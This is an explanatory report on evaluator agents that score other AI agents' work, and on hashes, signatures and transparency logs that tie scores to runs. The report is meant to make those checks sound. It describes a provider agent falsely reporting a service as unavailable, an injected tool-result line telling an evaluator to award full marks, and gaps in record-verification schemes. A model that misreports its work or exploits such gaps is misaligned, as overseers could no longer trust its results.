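# Independent evaluator agents and verifiable records of their scores

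## Evaluator agents, execution records and evaluation records

An evaluator agent is an AI agent that inspects another AI agent's work and returns a score or verdict. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. Developers use evaluator agents to test their own systems. Some recent proposals also have them check paid work before the customer accepts it, with the score issued as a signed record that points to a record of the work.

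Suppose a manufacturer needs a new supplier of cardboard boxes. It hires a provider agent, the agent that does the task, to compare ten suppliers on price, delivery time and certification. The provider agent searches the web, opens price lists, fills in a spreadsheet and delivers a twelve-page report that recommends one supplier. An evaluator agent then reads the report, checks some of its figures and scores it 87 out of 100.

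The provider agent could have graded its own report at almost no extra cost, but the buyer has reasons to discount such a grade. The company that runs the provider agent wants to be paid. A model that misread a price list while writing the report may well misread it again while checking. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated evaluation, lists a preference for their own output patterns among the known biases of models that judge in a single pass. The company also controls what the buyer sees, so it could run the task five times and deliver the most impressive result. The buyer can hardly tell a correct report from a plausible one without repeating the comparison it hired the provider to do.

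### The two records

Two records can support the score of 87. The execution record covers what the provider agent did in one run: the instruction it received, each search it made and page it opened, what came back, and the report it delivered. The evaluation record identifies that report, the evaluator agent that judged it, the scoring procedure, the evidence and the result. Each agent's record normally comes from its operator, the company that runs the agent and holds its signing keys. The evaluator agent therefore often relies on an execution record written by the party being judged, and an omission in that record carries over into the evaluation unless the evaluator agent also checks other sources.

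An evaluation record can contain only a score. *Verify by Doing* (2026), a paper on evaluators that open the files a run leaves behind, describes a more detailed record. Each finding includes the candidate result under inspection, a proposition about it, the observations with their sources, and an assessment with its uncertainty. For the box suppliers, the proposition might be that supplier 4 charges €0.42 a box. The observation is a price of €0.48 on that supplier's current list, with the page address. The assessment is that the report has the price wrong, with some doubt because the list may have changed since the provider agent read it. The provider's operator can contest a finding like that much more easily than a score of 87 alone.

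How much must a record keep? Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, a proposed format for evaluation evidence, give an exact test. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be any two possible runs, E(τ) the evidence that the record would retain from a run, and c(τ) the true value of some claim about it. The evidence suffices for the claim exactly when

E(τ₁) = E(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

A record is enough to check a claim only if runs where the claim is true leave different evidence from runs where it is false. Suppose the claim is that the evaluator agent opened all ten price lists. An agent that opened all ten and one that opened none could both give a score of 87, so a reader can't check the claim from the score alone, but can from a faithful log of the pages opened. Each claim has to be tested separately, because a record that is enough to confirm that the points add up may be far too little to confirm that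 the recommendation is sound.

### Hashes, signatures and transparency logs

The link, or binding, between an evaluation record and the work evaluated usually relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of data. According to *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a hash algorithm maps a message of any length to a digest of fixed length. The SHA-256 algorithm produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is the twelve-page report or a one-line email. Any change to the message will very probably change the digest, as NIST notes in its standard for these algorithms, and nobody can feasibly construct two different messages with the same digest. If the evaluation record contains the report's hash, the buyer can hash the file it received and check that the two match, which ties the score to that exact file. A mismatch shows only that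 the files differ, since a corrected typo can cause one just as a changed recommendation can.

Hashes also let a record refer to confidential material without reproducing it, but a hash alone protects short values poorly. Anyone who has the hash of a secret price per box can hash every plausible price until one matches. Zhu and Chang address this by including a fresh secret random number in the calculation.

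A digital signature also identifies who issued the evaluation record. The evaluator's operator keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. It hashes the record, computes the signature from that hash and the private key, and sends the record and signature together. The buyer hashes the record again and checks the signature with the public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes, so the security of the scheme depends on keeping that key secret, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). NIST's *Digital Signatures* says a successful check assures the buyer that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The buyer still needs a trustworthy source, such as a certificate, to confirm whose key it is. Without a signature, someone could change a score from 78 to 87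 undetected before the record reaches the buyer. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent evaluations, acknowledges that reports in its current release are unsigned and that any party in the chain could edit them.

An evaluation record signed by its issuer is an attestation, or signed claim. The signature does not stop the issuer from later signing a different statement or quietly dropping an awkward one. Transparency logs address this problem. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a standards document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how one works. An issuer submits a signed statement to the log service, which verifies the signature and checks the statement against its own admission policy. The service then appends the statement to the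 log and returns a receipt, a signed proof of inclusion that anyone can verify offline. Any alteration, deletion or reordering of entries must be detectable, and every reader must see the same sequence. Separate IETF drafts cover signed execution records.

The service does not assess a statement's content. The issuer may encrypt the content or submit a statement that covers only its hash. Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation and write that transparency does not prevent dishonest issuers but holds them accountable. If the evaluator's operator registers a score of 61 and then registers one of 87 after the provider complains, the buyer can find both in the log. The log would not show the 61 if the operator had never registered it.

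### Rubrics

The score of 87 is hard to interpret without the rubric, the written criteria the evaluator agent uses to score. The manufacturer's rubric might divide 100 points among five criteria. The table shows two imaginary reports with the same total.

| Criterion | Points available | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten suppliers covered | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Prices correct | 30 | 24 | 30 |
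| Delivery times and certificates correct | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Recommendation follows from the facts | 20 | 16 | 7 |
| Clear presentation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 87 | 87 |

Report A has a few wrong figures but makes a reasonable recommendation. Report B has every figure right but recommends a supplier that cannot deliver the volume the manufacturer needs. A buyer who only wants to know where to order would much prefer Report A, while a buyer who wants the data for its own analysis would prefer Report B. The weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and the evaluator agent applies that judgement without testing it.

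Criteria can also concern the run. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, propose five: whether the agent met the user's goal, whether its actions were consistent with its earlier ones, whether it wasted steps, whether its plan suited the goal, and whether it kept to the plan. A separate language-model judge scores each criterion and gives written reasons. Judging most of these criteria requires the execution record, since a finished report seldom shows which searches the provider agent skipped.

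### A model asked once and an agent that checks

The simplest way to obtain a score such as 87 is to ask a language model for one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, supplies a question and a response, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where ŷ is the verdict, x is the item under evaluation, and C is the context supplied with it, such as a rubric or a reference answer. The model could detect that the report covers nine suppliers where the buyer asked for ten, or that the recommendation contradicts the price table, but it could detect that supplier 4 raised its prices last month only if C included the new price list.

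An evaluator agent can gather evidence that is missing from the report it is judging. In the scheme of You and colleagues, it starts from the report, then repeatedly chooses an action, receives an observation and adds that to what it already knows. It derives the verdict from everything gathered by the end. It might open supplier 4's price list, find the discrepancy, check the other nine lists as a result, and then search a public register for the certificates. Some of the missing evidence concerns the world outside the text, such as the contents of a live web page or a workbook, and some consists of facts that the model never learned. The evaluator agent can also follow the whole chain of the provider agent's actions, a capability that *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review of the field, treats as central to the approach.

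You et al. count a system as an evaluator agent, whatever the product is called, only if it performs at least one operation that obtains evidence, verifies something specific or reassesses a judgement in the light of another check, and the result feeds into the verdict. A fixed checklist of look-ups qualifies, even though the agent doesn't choose the order, but ten copies of the same prompt with a vote at the end do not. An evaluator agent with a browser may also finish a particular job without opening a page, and its score is then based on no more evidence than a single prompt's would be. The buyer can find this out only from the evidence listed in the evaluation record.

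### Three senses of independence

People call an evaluator independent for at least three reasons, and they do not always come together.

An evaluator agent can be independent in the sense that a different organisation runs it, which keeps the provider's operator from writing or editing its own grade. Separate signing keys are weak evidence of this, because one company can hold any number of keys. Zhu and Chang state plainly that one operator controls all the keys in the prototype they describe, although different roles have different keys.

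Using a different language model for the evaluator agent than for the provider agent reduces the risk that both misread a price list in the same way, or that the evaluator favours its own style. Two unrelated companies may still build their agents on the same model, and even different models can make the same errors because developers train many of them on similar text.

The last is that the evaluator's operator has no stake in the result. If the provider chooses and pays the evaluator, a generous evaluator will get more work. The incentive to be generous is even more direct if the fee is due only when the report passes. A stake can also lead to harsher scores, for example when the operator sells a competing supplier-comparison service and wants this one to look bad.

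A buyer has to check each property in a different way. A certificate can connect a signing key to a company. The model's name in an evaluation record is the operator's claim, unless special hardware attests to the program that ran. To find out who pays whom, the buyer may have to ask for the contracts.

### Four questions to ask of a record

Four questions apply to any evaluation record, whichever system issued it:

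1. Who issued this record, and is it unaltered?
2. Which output and run does it concern?
3. Which procedure produced the score?
4. Is the score right?

A valid signature shows who issued the record and that it has not been altered since signing, provided that the private key stayed secret and the buyer knows whose key it is. It shows nothing else about the evaluation, such as whether the score is accurate, because an issuer can sign a record with any contents.

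If the evaluation record describes the work only as "supplier comparison", the provider could attach it to a later version with a different recommendation, and the signature would still verify. The record needs the report's hash, and the buyer has to check that hash against the report they received. Tying the score to the actual run is harder, because a hash of the execution record ties the score only to that record, which may be an incomplete or invented account of what the provider agent did. The agent's version also matters. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* describes planned hashes of the test definition, the agent revision and the model identifiers, so that an outside evaluator could confirm that a published result belongs to the version it is supposed to describe.

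An operator could misreport the procedure by sending the report once to a cheap model and signing a record that lists an expensive one and thirty page visits. The signature would make the operator accountable for the lie but wouldn't reveal it. The procedure also includes how evaluations are selected. If a provider commissions five evaluations and forwards only the one with the highest score, the record it forwards is still genuine. Zhu and Chang point out that no single record can prove that a set is complete. To prove that, someone has to commit to a list of the expected runs before seeing any results.

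The score of 87 may be wrong even when the issuer, the report, the run and the procedure are all established. The evaluator agent may have misread a certificate, or the rubric may reward tidy tables over a usable recommendation. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for signed digital credentials, states that a credential being verifiable does not imply that its claims are true. A score that was right at first can also become wrong over time. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a signature may still verify after the information it covers has proved unreliable. Checking whether the score is right requires evidence from outside the record, such as a purchasing expert's grade for the same report, measurements of how often evaluator models agree with experts, or the boxes that arrive after the manufacturer places its order.

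## An evaluator agent that inspects finished computer work in NorthCUA

NorthCUA is a family of AI agents that operate desktop programs and websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The NorthCUA Team at Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng describes it in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). The system includes an evaluator agent that examines jobs after the provider agent has stopped working. A job might be to filter a spreadsheet for pending orders and save it, or to turn a workbook into a PDF. For some jobs, the team writes a script that checks the saved file. The evaluator agent judges results for which such a script would be hard to write and validate, because correctness depends on content, layout or state that exists only inside an application.

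### The request, the criteria and the run

The evaluator agent starts with the user's request, a set of criteria and a compact view of the execution record. The template for turning a request into criteria specifies three to seven, each specific enough to check on its own. For a PDF export, they might cover the contents, the destination folder and the file format. The provider agent's method counts towards acceptance only if the user explicitly required a procedure. The system writes these criteria before it scores the run, which makes it harder to fit them to what the provider agent delivered. The web version has eight fixed criteria instead.

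The complete execution record is too long to read at once. One of the team's showcase runs, a 3D model built in Blender, took 1,805 recorded steps, many with a screenshot. The evaluator agent therefore looks up details as questions arise. It can open a single numbered step, list the saved files of one kind, search the results of a particular tool, read the stored structure of a web page, or compare two screenshots. If the request was to highlight overdue invoices, it might go straight to the steps where the provider agent set the highlighting.

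A mistake in a step that the evaluator agent never opens may not affect its verdict. The protocol partly compensates for this by requiring the final report to list the evaluator's operations and the evidence for each judgement.

### Inspecting the software while it still runs

The provider agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer set up for one job. The NorthCUA software shuts the sandbox down only after the inspection is over. During the inspection, the evaluator agent can take new screenshots, list the open windows and run shell commands from an approved read-only list. On web tasks, it can also use the provider agent's browser session, with the same tabs and page state.

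The *NorthCUA Technical Report* illustrates the value of this with the PDF export. The execution record shows only that the provider agent issued an export command, and the folder shows only that a PDF exists. To check whether the PDF contains the right figures, the evaluator has to open it and compare it with the workbook. In another example, a PDF has every required page, but its text is saved as an image, so a search for "Quarterly" finds nothing. Neither a file check nor a screenshot would reveal this.

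In one recorded case, a separate testing agent checked a car company's homepage. It clicked a "Learn more" button and waited, and the confirmation message disappeared. It then narrowed the page to 320 pixels, and the navigation links covered the logo. After a coding agent repaired both defects, the testing agent repeated the click, waited three seconds, tried the narrow width again and reported a pass. This second round covered three of the five items on a checklist, so anyone reading such a record needs to know which items "PASS" refers to.

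An evaluator agent that can click and type may change the work it is judging. Suppose the provider agent in the box-supplier example filled in the price table but never saved it. If the evaluator agent closes the window and accepts the prompt to save, the file on disk will contain the table, and anyone who checks the file later will credit the provider agent with finished work. A stray keystroke could also delete a row and make good work look bad. Even reading a message can change its status, because most mail programs mark a message as read once somebody opens it.

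NorthCUA's protocol gives the provider agent credit only for the state it left behind. The system stores evidence of that state apart from the log of the evaluator's own operations. The evaluator agent should prefer read-only checks, and it needs explicit permission for anything that changes the state. A check that might alter the work requires a way to preserve the original, such as a copy. If none exists, the evaluator agent uses the saved evidence or leaves the criterion unresolved. Separating the provider's work from the evaluator's also matters for a signed evaluation record, because a hash of the workspace taken after the inspection would bind the score to a mixture of both.

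The evaluator agent can also fail. Its command may crash, its budget may run out, or two observations may conflict. The protocol distinguishes these problems from a failure by the provider agent. The team's proposed rules for browser tests make a similar distinction. For example, if a record title goes back to its old wording after a reload, this points to a defect in the website only if the save and the reload both went through. If the tester never managed to press Save, the old title isn't evidence about whether the site works.

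### From findings to a completion rating

Once it has checked the criteria one by one, the evaluator agent closes the evaluation by filling in a form. These fields are compulsory:

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict | success, partial, failure, uncertain |
| Outcome label | success, failure, uncertain |
| Completion rating | 1 to 5 |
| Process rating | 1 to 5 |
| Confidence rating | 1 to 5 |
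| Controllability | controllable, uncontrollable, mixed, unknown |
| Reason | text that refers to the evidence |

The evaluator agent weighs its findings and then enters a numerical completion rating. The chosen configuration determines the criteria, their weights and any conversion into a training reward. Automatic validation checks only the form's structure, so it can detect a missing rating but can't determine whether a rating is justified. To check that, a reader has to go back to the findings for each criterion.

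The process has a separate rating because a provider agent can reach the right result badly, for instance after fifty pointless clicks or with an unrequested change to another file. An agent can also work well but fail because a website goes down. The controllability field distinguishes such failures from the agent's own mistakes.

NorthCUA's headline results do not measure how often the completion rating is right. They measure the provider agent's performance, as scored by the benchmarks' own programs. The largest model, NorthCUA-Pro, completed 88.6% of 361 desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified and 73.9% of 812 web tasks in WebArena-Verified. The team does test its checking scripts directly. It prepares outcomes whose correct verdict follows from the request, such as a complete result, one without the required export and one with a protected record changed, and repairs the script wherever its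 verdict differs from the correct one. An evaluator agent could be tested the same way, using prepared workspaces instead of runs whose true quality nobody has established.

### Several evaluators, one pool of candidates

*Verify by Doing*, by researchers at Ant International and Zhejiang University, measures an evaluator agent more directly. Its setting differs from NorthCUA's in that the provider agent attempts the same task several times and the evaluator has to help choose the best attempt, without a reference answer. The main procedure has three rounds of two attempts. From the second round on, each round can go as follows:

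1. The provider agent produces two new candidates, which join the earlier ones.
2. Two versions of the evaluator agent, the current one and one with revised instructions, inspect the same pool of candidates independently.
3. A reviewer with fixed instructions compares the two inspection reports twice, in both orders. The revised evaluator replaces the current one only if it wins both times.
4. A selector, also with fixed instructions, reads the findings of the surviving evaluator and picks a candidate.

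The paper writes the selection as

d = Π(x, B, F_Φ(B)),

where x is the task, B the pool of candidates, Φ the evaluator's instructions, F_Φ(B) the findings it produces on that pool, Π the selector and d the decision. The task and the selector stay the same throughout. A revision of Φ can therefore change which evidence the selector sees and how the evaluator has assessed it, but it can't change what the user asked for.

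The paper's spreadsheet example shows why the instructions might need revision. The task calls for a budget workbook that assigns each expense to the right payer, has consistent expense totals and gives revenue after tax. The initial evaluator agent checked labels and headers, which can confirm that there is a row called "Total expenses". Suppose, with invented figures, that the expenses above that row are 4,000, 2,500 and 1,200, and that the total reads 7,200. The label is correct, but the total is 500 too low. A correct workbook with the same headers would give the evaluator the same evidence, so by Zhu and Chang's test, the evidence is not enough to support the claim that the totals agree.

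The revised evaluator agent used four queries to read the expense and revenue cells in the tables. The researchers later used those cells to recompute nine sums and seven after-tax figures, and all were correct. In this case, the deeper check supported a claim that nobody had tested. It found no errors and did not change which workbook was chosen. It also could not confirm that the workbook met the requirement about who paid each expense, because the totals are the same whoever paid. To check the payers, the evaluator agent has to compare the workbook with the source records.

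In another case in the paper, the provider agent was asked to follow up a webinar by sending emails and updating customer records. It left out the records and said the record service was unavailable, though it had never tried the service. The initial evaluator agent accepted this explanation. A later inspection queried the saved state of that attempt and a newer one, and found the requested customer record only in the newer one.

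### What the Verify by Doing tests measured

The cleanest test in *Verify by Doing* compares three evaluators on the same outputs. The researchers generated six outputs for each of 600 business-workflow tasks from AutomationBench, a benchmark that scores the saved state of the applications, and each evaluator chose one output per task. The chosen output passed the benchmark's checks in 31.2% of tasks with the initial evaluator, 35.8% with the paper's final evaluator, and 33.4% with the evaluator from the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a competing method that also revises its evaluator. All figures are averages over three runs.

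The gain of 4.6 percentage points is about 28 extra tasks out of 600, and better provider work can't explain it because the outputs were identical. The percentages don't measure the evaluators' accuracy, because even a perfect evaluator has to pick a failure when all six outputs fail.

In one of those tasks, a small difference in the final summary decided which candidate passed. Each candidate had sent three invoices totaling $7,200 and updated the tracker. The instructions said to list only the items acted on in the summary, but one candidate also listed five sponsors it had skipped. The initial evaluator agent changed its choice when the candidates were shown in reverse order, judging their business effects equivalent. A tie-break rule then picked the output that failed. The revised evaluator agent checked the summary against the instruction and chose the passing output in both orders.

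The researchers also removed parts of the method and reran it from the start:

| Version | AutomationBench, pass rate | Banking, pass rate | GDPval, rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Evaluator reads existing records, makes no new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Evaluator inspects, but its instructions never change | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |

Banking is a set of 97 customer-service dialogues, and the GDPval column covers 133 professional documents and spreadsheets. New inspections raised scores on all three sets, by 1.9 to 3.5 points. The consistent direction is some reassurance, but each figure rests on three runs with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.6 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The GDPval scores also come from another language model that applied the official rubrics.

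The procedure also decides whether to adopt revised instructions for the provider agent. Official scores, which the system could not see during the run, later showed that 419 revisions produced worse output than the version they were compared with. The procedure had adopted 45 of them, a false acceptance rate (the share of bad results that get through) of 10.7%. The competing method adopted 49 of its 170 worse revisions, or 28.8%. These decisions depend on the selector and the acceptance rule as well as the evaluator agent, so the lower rate is a result of the whole procedure.

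An evaluator agent with more evidence can still misread it. In a task about overdue invoices, the agent mistook the time a file was written for the report's business date. It put all six invoices in the oldest overdue category and replaced a passing output with a failing one.

### Fixed tasks and withheld answers in AgentEval

NorthCUA and *Verify by Doing* focus on what the evaluator inspects, while *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) focuses more on what must be settled before the provider agent starts. The Alibaba Cloud system tests agents in simulated business settings such as refunds and support tickets. Ordinary programs check the recorded state and events against written obligations. The system is therefore not an evaluator agent in this report's sense, but its rules would suit one.

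Before a run, the system freezes the identity of the task and the measurement, including the specification and the checker version. An operator can't swap in an easier specification unnoticed after a poor result, because the stored identities would no longer match. The provider agent receives the task, the observations it is entitled to and descriptions of its tools. It can't access the expected answers, the hidden state of the simulated business or a second, separately written checker. An agent that could read the expected refund amount might copy it without looking up the order.

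A check can return five results. For a refund they would work roughly like this:

- PASS: the evidence establishes every obligation, for example that the money moved exactly once, in the right amount and for the authorised order.
- FAIL: the evidence establishes a violation, such as a second payment. Some unrelated fact may be missing, and the result is still FAIL.
- PARTIAL: the agent met some obligations and not others. Gao's analysis counts this as not satisfied.
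- UNKNOWN: the available facts establish neither success nor a violation.
- INVALID: the evidence doesn't belong to this task, run or specification.

Software can easily report FAIL when it should report UNKNOWN. In an earlier study, Gao copied the evidence from 192 recorded runs of a retail customer-service benchmark and removed the fields needed to judge a product return from the copies. The plain checker reported FAIL for all 192 copies, although separate checks had found that the return was done correctly in 187 of the original runs. A version that first tested whether the evidence was complete reported UNKNOWN for all 192.

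The main test of the current system was 32 runs with two language models. Thirty runs finished, and the system's checks gave 23 PASS, 2 FAIL and 5 UNKNOWN. The second checker agreed on all thirty. In the five UNKNOWN runs, the provider agent had asked for clarification before creating a document and never received a trusted reply. A check that looked only for the finished document would have counted all five as failures.

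The complete agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The second checker at first required a tool receipt for every action the agent chose, although refused actions don't produce one. Gao corrected this after the results were in and applied the correction to all 32 runs, which changed six decisions about whether a record was eligible. Both checkers also apply the same written obligations, so their agreement suggests that the software does what the specification requires but leaves open whether the specification requires the right things. This mattered in ten runs of the retail study, where the return was handled correctly but the customer's request as a whole failed. In one, the agent returned a thermostat but did not make a requested change to a separate order for a mouse.

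In another experiment, on bindings, Gao took evidence from six finished runs and damaged each in eight ways, making 48 altered copies. Some had a missing file or changed bytes. In others, Gao changed the specification, the random seed or the run the evidence referred to, then recomputed the hashes so that everything looked consistent. A check of the hashes alone accepted 36 of the 48 copies. The full check, which also compared the records with the identities frozen at the start, accepted none. A hash can confirm that a specification is intact, but not that the run used it.

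### When the evaluator also teaches the provider agent

NorthCUA also uses its evaluator agent's reports to choose which runs are good enough to imitate in the first training stage. The resulting collection holds more than 100,000 runs and over four million steps. If the evaluator agent tends to pass PDFs with unsearchable text, the collection will contain them, and the next provider agent will learn to make them. The same evaluator agent will probably pass those PDFs too. A high score from it is therefore weaker evidence of good work for the new agent than for an agent that wasn't trained on runs it selected.

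The team also trains the model on the evaluator agent's inspections, so that it learns how to check a result. This may well make it more careful. It also teaches the future provider agent how its work will be judged.

The later stages rely less on the evaluator agent. The second stage uses about 3,000 long runs whose results passed checking scripts. The third stage is reinforcement learning on roughly 1,500 desktop and 500 web tasks, with rewards from scripts. This limits how much the evaluator agent's blind spots can affect training. However, the same team is responsible for the scripts, the evaluator agent and the models, so a buyer of work by a NorthCUA agent would have good reason to want a score from someone else's evaluator.

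In *Verify by Doing*, the provider agent's instructions change during the task based on the evaluator's findings, while the models' weights stay fixed. In one case, two attempts had failed to read a contact spreadsheet. The evaluator agent found another way to open it, this method was added to the provider agent's instructions, and the next attempt sent the press release successfully. This helps the user, but it means the evaluator agent has contributed to the work it is judging. The same language model also plays every role within a task, and the paper acknowledges that the provider, evaluator and reviewer may make the same errors when interpreting evidence.

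AgentEval separates the two sides further by keeping the provider agent under test out of the process that can turn a verified failure into a new test case. The test recipe required an explicit reply from the requester before a failure could be used this way. Both failures in the main test lacked that reply, so the system added no new case.

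## The IETF drafts for signed execution records

An evaluation record can point to a particular run only if somebody has recorded that run under its own identifier, in a form nobody can change unnoticed. Several authors submitted formats for such records to the IETF in 2026. Some of these formats build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), the transparency-log architecture of Birkholz and colleagues.

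SCITT passed IETF review and became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. The agent formats, by contrast, are Internet-Drafts, which individuals submit on their own behalf and which expire after six months unless the author posts a new version. The IETF asks readers to cite them only as work in progress.

| Format | Version | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| AgentInteractionRecord | First, April 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
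| Execution Context Tokens | First, February 2026 | 29 August 2026 |
| Verifiable agent conversation records | First, February 2026 | 29 August 2026 |
| Execution outcome attestation | First, April 2026 | 6 October 2026 |
| XAIP receipts | Fourth, July 2026 | 3 January 2027 |
| Agent action receipts | Second, August 2026 | 16 February 2027 |

By 7 October 2026, three of these expiry dates had passed, and the AgentInteractionRecord draft was due to expire eight days later. A developer can still implement an expired draft, but may find that nobody maintains it.

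### One record per action

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes the AgentInteractionRecord, a signed record that an operator writes for each "material action" of its agent. An action is material if it moves money, makes or changes a contract, touches regulated data, makes a decision that affects a person's rights, or commits an outside system to something hard to undo. The predefined action types are mostly payments, trades, contracts and credit decisions.

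A comparison of box suppliers fits this list less neatly. Emirdag recommends treating any action with externally observable consequences as material, so delivering the report would probably count, but the operator would have to define its own action type. The searches and page visits would then appear as tool calls inside that one record. These fields matter most for a later score:

| Field | Contents for the supplier report |
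|---|---|
| record_id | Unique identifier of the record |
| agent_id | The deployed agent, unchanged when the operator updates its model |
| agent_version | The model and software versions that ran |
| input_hash | Hash of the buyer's instruction |
| tool_calls | For each search or page visit: the tool, the time, hashes of its input and output, and whether it wrote anything |
| outcome_hash | Hash of the report |
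| outcome_state | Completed, failed, partially completed, reversed or awaiting confirmation |
| parent_record_id | Optional: the record of an earlier step in the same job |

A provider could collect good scores under one agent_id and then switch to a cheaper model. The identifier would stay the same, and only agent_version would show the change.

The record contains hashes of pages and reports, and the operator keeps the data. To check supplier 4's price as the provider agent saw it, the evaluator agent has to ask the provider's operator for the saved page, hash it and compare the result with the hash in the record. It can't do this if the operator has deleted the page.

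*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) instead puts the whole session into the signed record: the user's messages, the agent's replies, the arguments and result of each tool call, and the model's reasoning where available. An evaluator agent can read this record directly, but so can anyone else who obtains it, and it may contain a password that a user pasted into a prompt. The draft also warns that a record may contain malicious instructions that take effect when another AI system processes it. A provider could, for example, plant a line in a tool result that tells the evaluator agent to award full marks.

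### The hash chain and its four checks

Each AgentInteractionRecord carries a fingerprint of the one before it. The operator computes

content_hash = SHA-256(record)

chain_hash = SHA-256(content_hash ‖ previous chain_hash ‖ time of action ‖ agent_id)

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. For the first record, 32 zero bytes take the place of the missing predecessor. Emirdag fixes the length and byte order of every value, so any two correct programs get the same result. If someone changes a comma in record 12, its content hash changes, and so does its chain hash, which then no longer matches the value stored in record 13. Each agent_id has its own chain, and its operator has to finalise and sign one record before producing the next.

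Anyone who has the record, the details of its predecessor and the operator's public key can run four checks:

1. Payload: hash the record and compare the result with the content_hash in the signed header.
2. Chain: recompute the chain_hash from the values in the header.
3. Signature: verify the operator's signature.
4. Numbering: confirm that the sequence number is exactly one higher than the predecessor's.

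A record that passes all four checks counts as verified, meaning it is intact, in its proper position and signed by the claimed operator. As written, though, the chain check has a gap. It takes the predecessor's fingerprint from the record's own header, and none of the four steps includes comparing that value with the actual predecessor. An operator could rewrite and re-sign record 12, and both it and record 13 would still pass, so a careful verifier will also make that comparison.

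Emirdag does require the evidence custodian, the independent party that runs the transparency log, to make that comparison. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Before admitting a record, it checks the record's signature, format, numbering and link to the previous record. It then signs a receipt with its own key and issues it. The receipt gives the record's identifier, chain hash, sequence number and time of admission.

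The custodian must also reject any record that the operator captured more than five minutes before submitting it. But the operator supplies both the time of the action and the time of capture, and the rule doesn't limit the gap between them. An operator could therefore capture a record today and date the action to last month, although anyone who compared the two times would notice.

### Execution Context Tokens

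Some jobs involve several agents. One might collect prices, another check certificates and a third write the report. *Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows* (Nennemann, 2026) proposes that each agent sign a short token for every task it performs, listing the earlier tasks that task depended on. The token travels in the header of an ordinary web request, so the next agent receives the record with the request.

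In each token, jti identifies the task, exec_act names what the agent did, and par lists the identifiers of the task's parents. Optional hashes cover the input and output. For the supplier comparison, the main fields might look like this, with invented and shortened values:

```json
{"jti": "t1", "exec_act": "collect_prices", "par": []}
{"jti": "t2", "exec_act": "check_certificates", "par": []}
{"jti": "t3", "exec_act": "write_report", "par": ["t1", "t2"], "out_hash": "a41c..."}
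{"jti": "t4", "exec_act": "evaluate_report", "par": ["t3"]}
```

The tokens form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that their links run one way and never loop back. Emirdag's chain records one agent's actions in sequence, whereas this graph can show that the report drew on two tasks that different agents did in parallel. Nennemann does not define a token for evaluations, but an evaluator agent could record its work as another task, as in t4 here.

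An agent that receives a token first checks the signature and the issuer. It then confirms that the task identifier is new, that it can find every parent, that no parent has a later timestamp (with a 30-second allowance for clock differences), and that the links do not form a loop. If any of these checks fails, the agent must not carry out the request.

These rules suit agents in the middle of a job better than an evaluator that arrives afterwards. Nennemann recommends that tokens expire after 5 to 15 minutes, and the verification procedure rejects expired tokens. Each token also lists its intended recipients, and a verifier has to find its own name on that list. If the buyer hired an evaluator the next day, the tokens would have expired and would not list it as a recipient. The evaluator would have to rely on an optional append-only audit ledger that had checked and stored the tokens before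 they expired.

A token's links to the work it records and to its parent tokens are also fairly weak. Because the hashes are optional, a valid token can record that an agent wrote a report without identifying which one. The list of parents contains identifiers but no hashes of the parent tokens, so the link to a parent is reliable only as long as the ledger keeps a single unaltered token under each identifier. Nennemann's draft expired in August without a second version, and the IETF has archived it.

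### A score bound to one run

Neither the Emirdag draft nor the Nennemann draft defines an evaluation record, and the Emirdag draft explicitly excludes content evaluation and risk scoring. The example below pairs a simplified AgentInteractionRecord with an invented evaluation record, and all the values are invented too. In the real format, the sequence number and chain hashes are in a separate signed header.

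The provider's operator signs the execution record:

```json
{
  "record_id": "run-0193",
  "agent_id": "supplier-research",
  "operator_id": "provider.example",
  "input_hash": "3b7e...",
  "tool_calls": [
    {"tool_id": "open_page", "input_hash": "77d0...", "output_hash": "c2f8..."}
  ],
  "outcome_state": "completed",
  "outcome_hash": "a41c...",
  "sequence_number": 41,
  "prev_chain_hash": "5e19...",
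  "chain_hash": "d806..."
}
```

The evaluator's operator signs the evaluation record:

```json
{
  "evaluation_id": "eval-0058",
  "evaluator_id": "evaluator.example",
  "execution_record_id": "run-0193",
  "execution_record_hash": "d806...",
  "output_hash": "a41c...",
  "rubric_hash": "60bb...",
  "score": 87
}
```

The buyer uses the identifier to fetch the right execution record. The chain hash fixes the contents of that record and of everything earlier in the agent's log. The output hash ties the score to the report itself, so the buyer can check that link without the execution record. The output hash is not enough by itself, because two runs may produce the same file. If the score took account of the provider agent's method, the provider could present the score for a careful run as the score for a careless one.

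To check the binding, the buyer verifies the evaluator's signature, hashes the report it received and fetches run-0193. It runs the four checks on that record and compares the identifier, the output hash and the chain hash with those in the evaluation record. Tampering would show up as follows:

| Change | What the buyer finds |
|---|---|
| The provider delivers a different report | The file's hash matches neither record |
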